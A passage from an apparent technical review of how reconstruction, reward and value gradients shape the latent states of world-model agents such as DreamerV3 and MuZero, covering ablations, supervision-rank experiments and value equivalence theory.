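When the agent trains on a recording, the encoder $q$ and recurrent network $f$ compute each latent state, and the critic takes it as input. Unless the code detaches the state first, the critic's gradient flows back into $q$ and $f$. Like the decoder's gradient, it does not train $p$, but it can still change imagined trajectories because every imagined step uses $f$.

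The revised paper does not explain this path where it introduces the loss, and some of its wording suggests the opposite. It still describes the actor and critic as learning "purely from abstract trajectories of representations predicted by the world model", which is no longer accurate for the critic. However, its description of the three networks no longer includes the phrase "without sharing gradients". The paper's clearest evidence is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of the agent to test what it contributes. Hafner and colleagues stopped reward and value prediction gradients "from shaping its representations". Stopping the value gradients would have been pointless if they did not normally reach the latent state.

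The documentation for PyTorch's version of DreamerV3 is more explicit. According to it, the official DreamerV3 code also trains the critic on replayed sequences. In PyTorch's version, the input to the critic's loss on these sequences is not detached, so the loss "also trains the RSSM representation" if the world model returns its states with their gradients intact. The reference page for the critic's loss, *DreamerV3ValueLoss*, confirms this. Together with the ablation, the documentation makes it very likely that critic gradients update the world model in the 2024 agent, although it is direct evidence only for PyTorch's code.

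Gradients from the actor and critic losses on imagined trajectories do not reach the encoder, because the agent in the PyTorch training procedure detaches the replayed latent states before it starts to imagine from them. Detaching these states does not by itself stop gradients from reaching $f$ and $p$, which compute all the later ones. In the paper, however, these losses update only the weights of the actor and critic.

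DreamerV1 updated the world model, actor and critic separately, so each loss could change only the weights listed in its own update. The PyTorch optimizer for DreamerV3, which reproduces several of the procedures in the author's current code, updates all three networks jointly. With a joint optimizer, any gradient that reaches the world model changes it, so keeping the actor and critic losses from changing the world model depends entirely on detaching states in the right places.

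The table lists the losses in each version and whether they update the encoder or dynamics.

| Loss | V1 (2019) | V2 (2020) | V3 (January 2023) | V3 (April 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| End or continuation of episode | Yes, on tasks that can end early | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KL between encoder and predictor | Yes | Yes, split 0.8 to 0.2 | Yes, weights 0.5 and 0.1 | Yes, weights 1 and 0.1 |
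| Actor loss on imagined trajectories | No | No | No | No |
| Critic loss on imagined trajectories | No | No | No | No |
| Critic loss on replayed trajectories | Not used | Not used | Not used | Yes, if states stay attached; weight 0.3 |

We can't infer the critic's share of the latent state's training from its loss weight of 0.3 alone. By default, the image loss in the PyTorch implementation sums the errors over all pixels and colour channels, giving 12,288 terms for a 64 by 64 colour image, while the critic contributes one loss term per time step. The size of each gradient also depends on how well its head already predicts. Measuring the critic's share would require comparing the gradients during training.

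### Defaults that separate the critic again

In the 2024 paper, the replay critic loss also trains the latent state, but an agent built from PyTorch's components may not work this way. PyTorch's *DreamerV3ModelLoss*, the reference page for the world model's loss, lists a `detach_output` setting that is on by default. Unless the user turns it off, the replay critic loss trains the critic but cannot change the latent state.

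Other defaults differ from the 2024 paper. The loss for predicting whether the episode continues has a weight of 0, and the KL term uses V2's 0.8 balance unless the user chooses separate dynamics and representation losses. According to PyTorch, some defaults are older than its full implementation of the paper, its ready-made training recipes pass the paper's loss settings explicitly, and the named presets in the author's own code can differ from the paper's experiments.

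Two agents called "DreamerV3" can therefore differ in whether critic gradients shape the latent state. A study that probes such an agent should state whether the agent was trained with the replay critic loss and whether gradients from that loss flow into the replayed states.

The losses that train the world model can also change during an experiment. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, task reward gradients reach the world model only when the agents adapt to a task. After exploration, the researchers replace the reward predictor, actor and critic with new ones and train these for 5,000 updates while the world model is frozen. They then unfreeze it and let reward gradients train it for 200,000 steps as a simulated walker learns to run, or for 500,000 steps in Craftax, a survival game. Probes at the end of exploration and after adaptation would therefore examine latent states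 trained with different signals.

### What happened when researchers stopped image or reward gradients

Hafner and colleagues tested which gradients V2's latent state needs by training a slightly earlier version of the agent on 55 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game. They stopped the image loss's gradient before it entered the latent state in one variant, and the reward loss's gradient in another. In the second variant, the reward head still learned to predict rewards, and the actor and critic still used its predictions.

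| V2 variant | Games better | Games worse | Games tied | Median, relative to a professional gamer | Mean, relative to the human record, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | – | – | – | 1.64 | 0.25 |
| Reward gradient stopped | 15 | 22 | 18 | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| Image gradient stopped | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

In the median column, 0 stands for random play and 1 for a professional gamer. The last column shows each score relative to the human world record, with anything above the record counted as 1. Two scores are tied if they are within 5% of each other.

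Without image gradients, the agent hardly learned to play. The effect of reward gradients is much less clear. The 37 games without a tie split 22 to 15. If reward gradients made no difference and each of these games were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three. Hafner and colleagues also note that the score differences were small.

One summary measure seems to contradict this. The average score relative to a professional gamer fell from 11.33 to 6.18 when reward gradients were stopped. Hafner and colleagues advise against relying on this average because a few games with very high scores dominate it. The 11.33 may also be a copying error, since it matches the figure they give for the final version of V2, while the other three summary scores differ between the versions. If so, the fall could be much smaller.

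"Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models" suggests that a latent state trained without reward gradients may generalise better to new situations, because it is not specialised to rewards the agent has already met. The agent without reward gradients scored higher on 15 games, which is consistent with this explanation but could also be ordinary variation between training runs. A direct test would compare agents trained with and without reward gradients in situations that neither had trained on.

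Reconstruction may also fail to preserve small objects, a weakness that average scores don't show. V2 did worse than the earlier agents on Video Pinball, where the ball occupies a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the image loss gave too weak a training signal for the model to encode the ball. V2 also used the reward gradient, so if they are right, that gradient did not compensate for the weak image signal.

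For the revised V3, Hafner and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 14 varied tasks. They stopped either the reconstruction gradients or the reward and value gradients, and compared the training curves with those of the full agent. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients, as in V2. They contrast this with most earlier agents, which learn their representations mainly from reward and value, and suggest that future versions could pretrain the world model on data without rewards.

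The DreamerV3 experiment also stopped value gradients, which never reached the latent state in DreamerV2. But it stopped them together with reward gradients, so it cannot isolate the effect of the replay critic loss. If the two kinds of gradient had opposite effects on some task, those effects would offset each other in the combined result.

### Why a stable score leaves the latent state's content open

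Both experiments measured an agent's score on its own task under its own policy. This score can stay the same while the content of the latent state changes. For example, the agent that could not distinguish rooms P and Q lost no reward as long as "right" remained the best choice in both. If value gradients encouraged DreamerV3 to merge states in this way, stopping those gradients might restore a distinction that matters for another policy without changing the score.

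The latent state can also keep the same information when one loss's gradient is removed, because other losses may require that information. For example, if a visible ball affects the reward, reconstructing the image still requires the ball's position, so the latent state may hold it with or without the reward gradient. The reward gradient might only make the position easier for a small network to extract. By contrast, the reconstruction loss does little to make the latent state store a timer that affects rewards but never appears on the screen. Results averaged over dozens of games combine both kinds of case.

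Without image gradients, performance collapsed, so the remaining losses did not produce a latent state from which the agent could learn to play well. It is hard to tell from this what the state contained. The state might lack important objects, or hold them in a form that makes long imagined trajectories unreliable.

A researcher could easily build the twin agents described earlier, and examine the replay critic loss on its own, by training both agents with this loss and turning on PyTorch's `detach_output` setting in only one. Both critics would then learn from replayed and imagined trajectories, and image and reward gradients would shape both latent states.

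## What a value gradient adds to the latent state

In the 2024 version of DreamerV3, gradients from the replay critic loss can reach the encoder, but Hafner and colleagues tested them only together with reward gradients. Some effects of value gradients can be predicted from the form of the critic's loss, and Vakalis has tested some of these effects in small, controlled world models.

### One direction at each state

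Take a critic $v$ that learns by squared error, with $G$ as its target. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient at the latent state $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=\big(v(s)-G\big)\,\nabla_s v(s)$$

The bracket is the prediction error, a single number. The other factor is the critic's slope, a vector of how fast the predicted value changes with each number in the latent state. The gradient pushes the latent state along the line set by the slope, and the error determines how hard it pushes and which way. A Dreamer latent state has more than a thousand numbers, but at any one state this loss pushes along only one line. A small change at right angles to that line doesn't change the predicted value, so it doesn't affect the critic's loss.

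The slope also depends on the policy. Suppose a robot faces two doors, and lights show it the reward behind each, $a$ on the left and $b$ on the right. The two rewards vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 across episodes. The table gives the true value and its slope with respect to $(a, b)$ under four policies.

| Policy | Value | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Left half the time | $0.5a + 0.5b$ | (0.5, 0.5) |
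| Left nine times in ten | $0.9a + 0.1b$ | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Always left | $a$ | (1, 0) |
| Always the better door | the larger of $a$ and $b$ | (1, 0) if $a > b$, (0, 1) if $b > a$ |

Every row has the same doors and lights. While the robot chooses at random, an accurate critic can train the encoder to represent only the sum of the two rewards. Once the robot always goes left, the critic's gradient contains no information about the right door.

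### How a value shortcut forms

Under the random policy, the encoder could store the average of $a$ and $b$ as one feature and discard everything else about the lights. This feature would be a value shortcut, meaning that it predicts value under the current policy without recording the facts that produce it. The critic would make no errors, even though the latent state would be the same for rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 as for rewards of 0.2 and 0.8.

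An actor that receives only this average cannot learn which door is better. Any policy it learns will earn 0.5 per episode on average, while a robot that used the lights would earn about 0.67. The shortcut can last because it prevents the actor from learning the policy that would make the critic's predictions wrong.

If the policy does change, for example to going left nine times in ten, the values of the two situations become 0.74 and 0.26. The critic still predicts 0.5 for both, and its errors push the two latent states apart. But the encoder can remove the errors just by changing its feature from $0.5a + 0.5b$ to $0.9a + 0.1b$. The new feature still mixes the two rewards, in proportions set by the policy. It therefore contains information about the policy, since two agents with different policies would encode the same lights differently.

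In an ordinary Dreamer agent, the image and reward losses discourage such a shortcut. It becomes a risk when these losses provide only a weak signal, for instance because the lights occupy a few pixels and the robot rarely opens one of the doors.

### How a single value can constrain several directions

In the last row of the table, the value is still one number, and its slope at each state has one direction, but that direction is $a$ in half of the episodes and $b$ in the other half. The encoder uses the same weights in every episode, so it must represent both rewards for the critic to be accurate in all of them.

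One way to count such directions is to average the outer product of the slope with itself over all states, $M = \mathbb{E}[\nabla V\,\nabla V^\top]$, where $V$ is the true value. For the random policy and the policy that picks the better door, this gives

$$M_{\text{random}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{better}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix has rank one and the second has rank two. Vakalis discusses a similar measure and cautions that it depends on the coordinates used to describe the state. It can also miss structure that does not appear in the slopes at individual states.

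In this example, a policy that responds to more of the environment produces a more informative value gradient. But the robot must be able to read both lights before it can adopt that policy, and the value gradient under the random policy does not give it this ability.

Recurrence also adds directions, even with a linear critic. Suppose that value depends only on a ball's position, and that the next position is the current position plus the velocity. At the next step, the critic's gradient points only along position. Backpropagating it one step through the recurrent network gives a gradient that points equally along position and velocity, because the next position depends equally on both. A critic can therefore train the encoder to represent velocity even though velocity is not in the value formula.

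DreamerV3's critic differs from the one in the squared-error derivation in that it outputs probabilities for a range of possible returns and learns by making the target more probable. Each training example still produces a single gradient vector at the latent state, but the vector's direction depends on both the target and the state.

### Four known coordinates and a distractor

Measuring how much of a task a value target puts into a latent state requires knowing the relevant facts in advance. In the preprint she first titled *The Rank-One Corner*, Vakalis builds environments where those facts are known. Her reference is what she calls the task closure, the smallest set of quantities a model needs to answer a chosen set of questions about the future.

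In the main experiments, the closure consists of four slowly changing numbers. A fixed formula turns them into a 64 by 64 image, in which each number controls one soft blob. A distractor that varies much more controls broad patterns across the whole frame, so every pixel depends on both the closure and the distractor. A linear predictor can still recover the four numbers from the image with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so if a trained latent state lacks them, the cause is not a lack of information in the image.

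The model is a DreamerV3-style RSSM with a deliberately small random part, $z$. It learns to reconstruct the images, and an extra head learns to predict a chosen target from $z$ alone. After training, Vakalis freezes the model and fits a linear probe from $z$ to each coordinate. She counts a coordinate as stored if the probe's score on held-out data is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average for models trained only on reconstruction. These baseline models store almost nothing about the four coordinates, because the distractor dominates the image loss. In a preliminary check without the distractor, the probes scored 0.87 to 0.89, so $z$ can represent coordinates of this kind.

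Vakalis describes each target by its supervision rank, the number of independent quantities the model has to predict. Let $L$ be the vector of coordinates and let the target be a set of linear combinations of them, $Y = U^\top L$. With $\Sigma_L$ for the covariance of the coordinates,

$$r_{\text{sup}}=\operatorname{rank}\big(U^\top\Sigma_L U\big)$$

A target consisting of $L_1 + L_2$ has rank one. The pair $(L_1, L_2)$ has rank two, and so does the triple $(L_1, L_2, L_1 + L_2)$, because its third entry is the sum of the other two. A coordinate that never varies in the training data adds nothing to the rank. In every case the loss is one number, the sum of the errors, but a target with higher rank requires more independent predictions to be right for that number to be small.

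### What the targets put into the latent state

With a single value as the target, the probes recovered very little of the closure.

| Training target | What the probe tried to recover | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One value, a linear combination of the coordinates | All four coordinates | 0.099 |
| One value, a linear combination of the coordinates | That combination | 0.487 |
| All four coordinates | All four coordinates | 0.765 |
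| A reward aligned with the distractor | The distractor | 0.874 |

The average $R^2$ of 0.099 across the four coordinates is low, but close to what a latent state would produce if it stored only one combination of them, imperfectly. If the coordinates vary independently and by equal amounts, storing one combination perfectly and nothing else would give an average of only 0.25. Storing that combination with an $R^2$ of 0.487 would give about 0.12.

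The distractor result is relevant to badly specified rewards. With the value target, the latent state gained information about whatever the reward depended on, and in this case that was the one part of the image Vakalis had designed to be irrelevant to the task.

She then varied the supervision rank from one to four. At each rank, the latent state stored as many coordinates as the target contained. Coordinates in the target reached an $R^2$ of about 0.8, while coordinates left out of it stayed near −0.05. When she shuffled the targets, recovery of the closure fell to −0.040.

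For a linear head, the upper limit follows from linear algebra. The best linear prediction of $r$ independent quantities depends on at most $r$ linear combinations of the numbers in $z$, so storing more would not improve it, however large $z$ is. The proof does not cover Vakalis's heads, which are nonlinear, but her results suggest that the same limit held in practice for what a linear probe could read.

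A target with four parts also produces a larger total gradient, which might account for the extra coordinates. Vakalis tested this by multiplying the weight of a one-part target by 4.5. The coordinate already in the latent state became easier to recover ($R^2$ rose from 0.84 to 0.92), but no second coordinate appeared. The control was imperfect because the reweighted target's gradient was still less than a quarter as large as the four-part target's (0.069 against 0.316).

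An added head predicted these targets. Vakalis repeated the experiment with the model's own value head, which had to predict the values of one to four different rewards. The right-hand column shows the result expected from perfect storage if the coordinates vary equally and independently.

| Independent values | Coordinates stored | $R^2$ across all four | With perfect storage |
|---|---|---|---|
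| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The evidence here is more limited. Vakalis did three training runs with two values and two runs for each of the other settings. In one of the three, an extra coordinate just crossed the threshold, so the count of two holds on average but not in every run. The value loss also grew about ninefold from one value to four, so the signal's strength was less well controlled than in the earlier comparison.

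An agent with one reward function and one critic corresponds to the first row only if its value is a linear function of the coordinates. Vakalis states that her single values have rank one because she built them that way, and that a nonlinear reward can have slopes in several directions. The policy that picks the better door is such a case. Her experiments also suggest that a designer could address a narrow value signal by training on several values that depend on different combinations of facts. Value equivalence, which requires a model to give the right value updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions, allows for this if the set is varied enough.

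### What a value target can push out

A target that adds information to a small latent state may displace other information. Vakalis tested this with a latent state that had as many variables as there were closure coordinates. As she increased the weight of the prediction target, the probes recovered more of the coordinates and less of the distractor. At an intermediate weight, the latent state held some of both, with an $R^2$ of about 0.42 for the coordinates and 0.29 for the distractor.

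Displacement at that intermediate weight appeared in several training runs. The full curve comes from a single run, in which image reconstruction also worsened at high weights, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. Vakalis predicts that a latent state with ample capacity would gain the new facts without losing the old ones, but she has not derived this.

Losing the distractor is harmless here because the task doesn't depend on it. But a value gradient cannot distinguish the distractor from a fact that affects only actions the current policy avoids, since neither changes that policy's value. Once the robot always turns left, a latent state with too little capacity could also lose information about the reward behind the right-hand door.

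### When the value gradient makes no difference

Vakalis found that value targets mattered only for facts that the model did not already learn from the rest of its training. In her control task, where a single frame reveals all four coordinates, even a model trained only to reconstruct stored them in both encoded and imagined states. In every training run, a model trained with a single reward also earned the same return as one trained with a family of values.

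This probably covers much of what an ordinary Dreamer agent sees, such as large objects that are always in view.

Vakalis tested memory for facts that are visible only briefly by showing her models a cue and then removing it. Models without a loss on the cue still remembered it almost perfectly after 5 steps, because the recurrent network carried it forward, but by 45 steps their memory was no better than chance. Models trained on a later prediction that required the cue remembered it at every delay she tested, provided the training window included both the cue and the prediction. With a shorter window, the same loss did not help. Because the loss was for a supervised prediction rather than a value, the experiment shows how a value gradient could lengthen an agent's memory, but not that it does.

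The prediction head's inputs also affect where the model stores the coordinates. In Vakalis's first design, the head could read the recurrent memory $h$ as well as $z$. The head used $h$ to predict its target, and probes on $z$ recovered the distractor but not the coordinates. The coordinates were missing from $z$ even when the image had no distractor. She therefore treats this result as a confound and lets the head read only $z$ in the experiments above. In those experiments, probes recover almost none of the coordinates from $h$ ($R^2$ of 0.04 or less).

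DreamerV3's critic takes both $h$ and $z$ as input, so in an unmodified agent a value gradient could change $h$ and leave $z$ unchanged. A researcher who probed only $z$ could then wrongly conclude that the critic had no effect. For the same reason, Vakalis's main results show what a value target can put into $z$ when it can only be met through $z$, but they don't show how an unmodified agent would divide the information between $h$ and $z$.

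The size of a loss is also a poor guide to its effect on what the latent state contains. Vakalis built a variable that a model could learn either from single frames or, with more difficulty, from changes over time. She measured how much the training loss rose when she removed each source, and predicted that the model would use the source whose removal raised the loss more. Instead, the model learned the variable from single frames even when removing the other source raised the loss far more. It could have used changes over time, since the same kind of model learned the variable from them with an $R^2$ of 0.897 when frame reconstruction was removed. The experiment compared two sources of observation, not a value loss with an image loss, but it still gives a reason to doubt that one can infer a critic's influence on the latent state from its share of the total loss.

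### A target that moves

In Vakalis's experiments on supervision rank, the targets are fixed linear combinations of coordinates she knows. None of the targets she describes comes from a critic that learns alongside a changing policy. An agent's critic differs from these targets in ways that could make its effect on the latent state broader or less stable.

It could be broader because the slope turns as the policy changes. If the robot's encoder learned $m_1 = 0.5a + 0.5b$ under the random policy, and then added $m_2 = 0.9a + 0.1b$ without losing $m_1$, both rewards would be recoverable, since

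$$a=\frac{m_2-0.2\,m_1}{0.8}$$

and $b$ then follows from $m_1$. Over a whole training run, a sequence of rank-one targets could thus leave several directions behind. But once the policy has changed, the critic's loss no longer depends on $m_1$, and the displacement experiment suggests that a small latent state might give it up. No experiment has tested which of these happens.

The gradient at the latent state depends on the critic's current slope, which is arbitrary before training. The critic's first errors therefore push the encoder along directions that have little to do with reward. This also happens with fixed targets, since Vakalis's heads start untrained too, but an agent's critic has the added difficulty that its targets come partly from its own predictions.

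The work is also limited because it is a preprint by a single author, and its rank experiments use one type of model and one family of synthetic images. When Vakalis replaced the categorical $z$ with a continuous one in the image model, she could no longer read on new recordings the coordinates she could read on the training data, although the new images still contained them. She has no explanation for this. She also applied her method for estimating the closure to a benchmark with 43 scored environments, only 16 of which the public can run. In those 16, the method could detect only about a third of the relevant structure and did not separate the environments where larger models help from those where they don't. Her results support the link between supervision rank and latent content well within her test setting, but the link is untested in agents that learn to act from natural images.

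### Aligning the latent state with value on purpose

Some designers build losses specifically so that value shapes the latent state. *WCM* (2026) introduces a "world critic model" for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It trains one encoder on the sum of a loss for predicting the next latent state, a squared-error loss between predicted value and actual return, and a regulariser. The actual return depends on the policy that produced the recording, so what the shared encoder learns from the value loss also depends on that policy. The objective doesn't include image reconstruction either, so the encoder lacks the protection against shortcuts that a decoder would provide.

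The regulariser, known as SIGReg, pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, because a model that only predicts its own latent states could otherwise make them all the same. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, the model without SIGReg succeeded on 2% of attempts at a pushing task, compared with 49% for the standard version, and a linear probe for the environment's state did far worse than guessing the average. Equal spread also prevents value from occupying the whole latent state, but it does not determine which facts occupy the remaining directions, so they could encode a distractor.

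Value-based training is spreading in self-driving research too. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from reconstruction towards objectives that reflect how useful a latent state is for planning. One system it covers, WorldRFT, fine-tunes its representation with rewards that penalise collisions. The survey warns that rewards can be sparse or incomplete, that models may then over-optimise a proxy for safety, and that image-quality metrics tend not to show the problem. Vakalis's distractor-aligned reward is a small example of how such over-optimisation could happen inside the latent state.

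*Boosting World Models Learning via Latent-Space Value Alignment* (ICML 2026) is the most direct attempt to add value alignment to existing world models. Models trained to predict observations use capacity on irrelevant detail, but models trained on value tend to perform worse. The paper's Value-Aligned World Model therefore keeps the usual training and adds a latent-space regulariser that favours features relevant to future outcomes. An adaptive weight balances this term against reconstruction, so the agent first learns the basic rules of its environment and later attends more to detail that matters for decisions. This order should also reduce the influence of an untrained critic.

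The abstract reports consistent improvements over existing methods on Atari 100k, a set of games in which the agent gets little experience, and on the DeepMind Control tasks, with almost no extra computation. It gives no figures for the improvements and mentions no measurements other than performance and computation. The gains could therefore come from new information in the latent state or only from easier access to information already there.

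## Latent states trained without reconstruction in MuZero and TD-MPC

MuZero and TD-MPC, unlike Dreamer, have no decoder to discourage value shortcuts. Both train their latent states to predict rewards and values. MuZero also trains them to predict the agent's action choices, while TD-MPC trains them to predict the agent's later latent states.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing successor to AlphaZero. Both agents plan with Monte Carlo tree search. They simulate many possible continuations from the current position, explore the promising ones more often, and then choose an action based on how often the search tried it. AlphaZero needed the game's rules for these simulations, whereas MuZero runs them in a learned model. MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi,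 and beat the best earlier agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues deliberately left reconstruction out of MuZero. They argue that an agent can't adapt its representation or model to planning if representation learning, model learning and planning are separate. They also think that a model trained to reproduce images uses most of its capacity for detail that may not matter.

### One MuZero training step

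MuZero has an encoder, a dynamics network and a prediction network, and trains all three together:

1. Draw a position from a recorded game and encode the observations up to that point into a latent state $s^0$. In Atari, the encoder receives the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions.
2. Run the dynamics network forward for $K = 5$ steps, using the actions the agent actually took in the recording. Each step produces a new latent state $s^k$ and a predicted reward $\hat r^k$. No further observations enter.
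3. Predict a value $\hat v^k$ and a policy $\hat\pi^k$ from each latent state.
4. Compare all these predictions with their targets and update the weights of all three networks.

The reward target is the recorded reward. The value target $G$ adds up the recorded rewards over the next ten steps in Atari and then adds the search's own estimate of what follows. In board games, it is the final result. The policy target $\pi$ is the search policy, meaning the share of simulations that the search gave to each action. The loss is

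$$L_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(r_{t+k},\hat r^k)+\ell^v(G_{t+k},\hat v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},\hat\pi^k)\Big]+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where each $\ell$ measures the error of one prediction and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The reward term has no role at $k=0$, before the first action, and MuZero omits it altogether in board games. There, the latent state learns only from values and search policies.

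There is no stop-gradient between the prediction network and the latent state, so the gradient from an error in the policy predicted three steps ahead flows back through three applications of the dynamics network and into the encoder. MuZero halves the gradient at the start of each application, so the gradient from an error five steps ahead reaches the encoder at 1/32 of the strength it would otherwise have. The value and policy predictions for the current position therefore have the most direct influence on what the encoder stores.

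Policy information can shape the latent states much more in MuZero than in Dreamer, because MuZero trains its world model to predict the agent's own choices, while Dreamer's actor loss never reaches the world model. MuZero's targets also change as the agent improves. The MuZero Reanalyze variant repeats the search on old recordings with the latest network and uses the new search policies as targets in 80% of updates, so two passes through the same recording can train the encoder towards different action choices. It also lowers the weight of the value loss to 0.25, while the policy and reward losses keep a weight of 1.

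### What the loss leaves open

The loss never compares a predicted latent state with an observation or with the encoding of a later observation. Suppose a latent state has two numbers and the value prediction is their sum. If the encoder maps the next observation to (0.3, 0.5) and the dynamics network predicts (0.8, 0), both states have a predicted value of 0.8. If the reward and policy predictions also match, the two states give the same loss, even though they may represent quite different situations.

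Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero's latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it" and that its only purpose is to predict policies, values and rewards. De Vries and colleagues (2021) found that MuZero's dynamics can diverge significantly from real transitions, as He, Moerland and colleagues report in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023).

MuZero's handling of illegal moves shows how the agent can cope with gaps in its model. It checks which moves are legal only at the current position and relies on its networks deeper in the search tree. Illegal moves never occur in the recorded games, so no loss trains the dynamics network to predict their results. This does no harm, because the policy network, trained on the same games, soon learns to give illegal moves almost no probability, and the search rarely tries them.

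### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto, Singh and Silver proposed value equivalence in 2020 as a way to say which errors a model may make. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which updates a value estimate by looking one step ahead. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state,

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward for the policy's next action, $s'$ is the state it leads to and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Write $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ for the same calculation inside a model. The model is value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if

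$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and }v\in\mathcal V$$

Larger sets impose more conditions, so fewer models qualify. Suppose "left" leads to state A, B or C with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and "right" has its own three probabilities. All rewards at this step are 0. The function $v_1$ assigns 0, 1 and 2 to A, B and C, while $v_2$ assigns 1 to B and 0 to the others.

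| Policies in the set | Functions in the set | Acceptable models of "left" | Acceptable models of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | $v_1$ | Any in which A and C are equally likely | Any |
| Always left | $v_1$, $v_2$ | Only the true probabilities | Any |
| Always left, always right | $v_1$, $v_2$ | Only the true probabilities | Only the true probabilities |

In the first row, a model may predict that "left" always leads to B, or that it leads to A or C with equal probability. Both predictions give the correct average of 1. A deterministic dynamics network like MuZero's can represent only the first, which is correct under value equivalence even though the real outcome is random. Adding functions determines what the model must predict for "left", but its predictions for "right" remain unconstrained until a policy that goes right is added.

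If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only a perfect model is value equivalent. Designers want much smaller sets, because a model that can ignore irrelevant facts needs less capacity. In the 2020 work, models trained for value equivalence could outperform conventional ones of the same capacity.

### Proper value equivalence and MuZero's loss

Choosing the functions is awkward, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, remove the need for it. Applying a policy's Bellman operator again and again leads to that policy's true value function, whatever function one starts from. They therefore require only that the model give the right value function for each policy:

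$$\mathcal M^\infty(\Pi)=\{\tilde m:\ \tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\ \text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\}$$

Here $\tilde v_\pi$ is the policy's value function in the model $\tilde m$, and $v_\pi$ is its value function in the real environment. Many imperfect models can satisfy this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy.

Grimm and colleagues prove that if every deterministic policy has the same value function in a model as in the environment, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The guarantee can fail if even one of these policies is left out, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may undervalue it.

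Even a properly value-equivalent model can misrepresent the environment. In a small grid world with four rooms, Grimm and colleagues compared the optimal policy's routes in the real environment with its routes in such a model. The model contained many diagonal moves that the real grid does not allow, but its errors cancelled out, so every policy still had the right value. The errors cancel only for the reward used in training, so they might not cancel if the agent were given a new goal.

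Grimm and colleagues then connect the idea to MuZero. They analyse a variant of its loss that uses squared errors and has no policy term, and they treat the search's value estimate as equal to the network's. They also assume that the error in the value estimate is not concentrated in states that the policy rarely visits. For the behaviour policy $\pi$, they show that

$$C\cdot\mathbb E\big[L^{\text{variant}}\big]\ \ge\ \big\lVert v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^{K}v_\pi\big\rVert^2$$

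The right-hand side adds the rewards the model predicts over $K$ steps under $\pi$ to the true value of the state the model reaches, then compares the total with the true value of the starting state. A low MuZero loss therefore limits how far the model can be from proper value equivalence, but only for the policy that produced the data and in the states that policy visits.

The bound is also loose. With MuZero's Atari settings (a discount factor of 0.997, five unrolled steps and ten-step returns), the constant $C$ in the proof is at least 4,700. A loss of 0.01 would guarantee only that the squared value error is below about 47. The actual error may be far smaller, since the bound covers the worst case. In random environments, the loss can't reach zero even for a perfect model, because sampled returns vary around their average.

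The theorem does not cover other policies. A model that merges rooms P and Q from the earlier example is properly value equivalent for an agent that always goes right, but its predictions about going left are wrong. MuZero's training is somewhat stricter than the theorem, because it feeds in recorded actions and checks the reward after each one, so every recorded sequence affects the model. But rare sequences have little effect, and they become rarer as training continues.

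In Atari, MuZero switches to choosing actions more greedily twice during training. Suppose the search gives 80% of its simulations to one action and 20% to another. The agent takes the second action 20% of the time in the first half of training, about 6% of the time in the third quarter and 0.4% in the last quarter.

Grimm and colleagues therefore enlarged the set of policies. They periodically stored the agent's policy and value function and added a loss for predicting the values of these past policies, correcting for the data having been collected by the current policy. On the 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames of experience, this raised MuZero's median score by a small but significant amount. The comparison used a version of MuZero without a replay buffer, and they point out that a buffer of old recordings may already provide part of the benefit. They measured scores, so the experiment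 does not show whether the model became more accurate for policies outside the enlarged set.

### How well MuZero's model evaluates other policies

He et al. tested directly whether MuZero's model is value equivalent. They used environments without randomness, the kind MuZero was designed for: Cart Pole (where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart), a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout.

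| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Longest horizon for evaluating policies | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Length of the action sequences in the full comparison | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Planning horizon in the search experiments | 16 | 128 | 32 |

From a given state, they ran the same action sequence in the real environment and in the model, and compared the discounted rewards over $h$ steps:

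$$\text{error}=\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r^{k}\Big|$$

This measure leaves out MuZero's value network, so a good value estimate at the end can't hide errors in the dynamics. To evaluate a whole policy, He and colleagues averaged the measure over the action sequences the policy would choose.

The first test used the agent's own behaviour policy, which is the easiest case. The model's error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with the horizon, even though no horizon was longer than the training sequences. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

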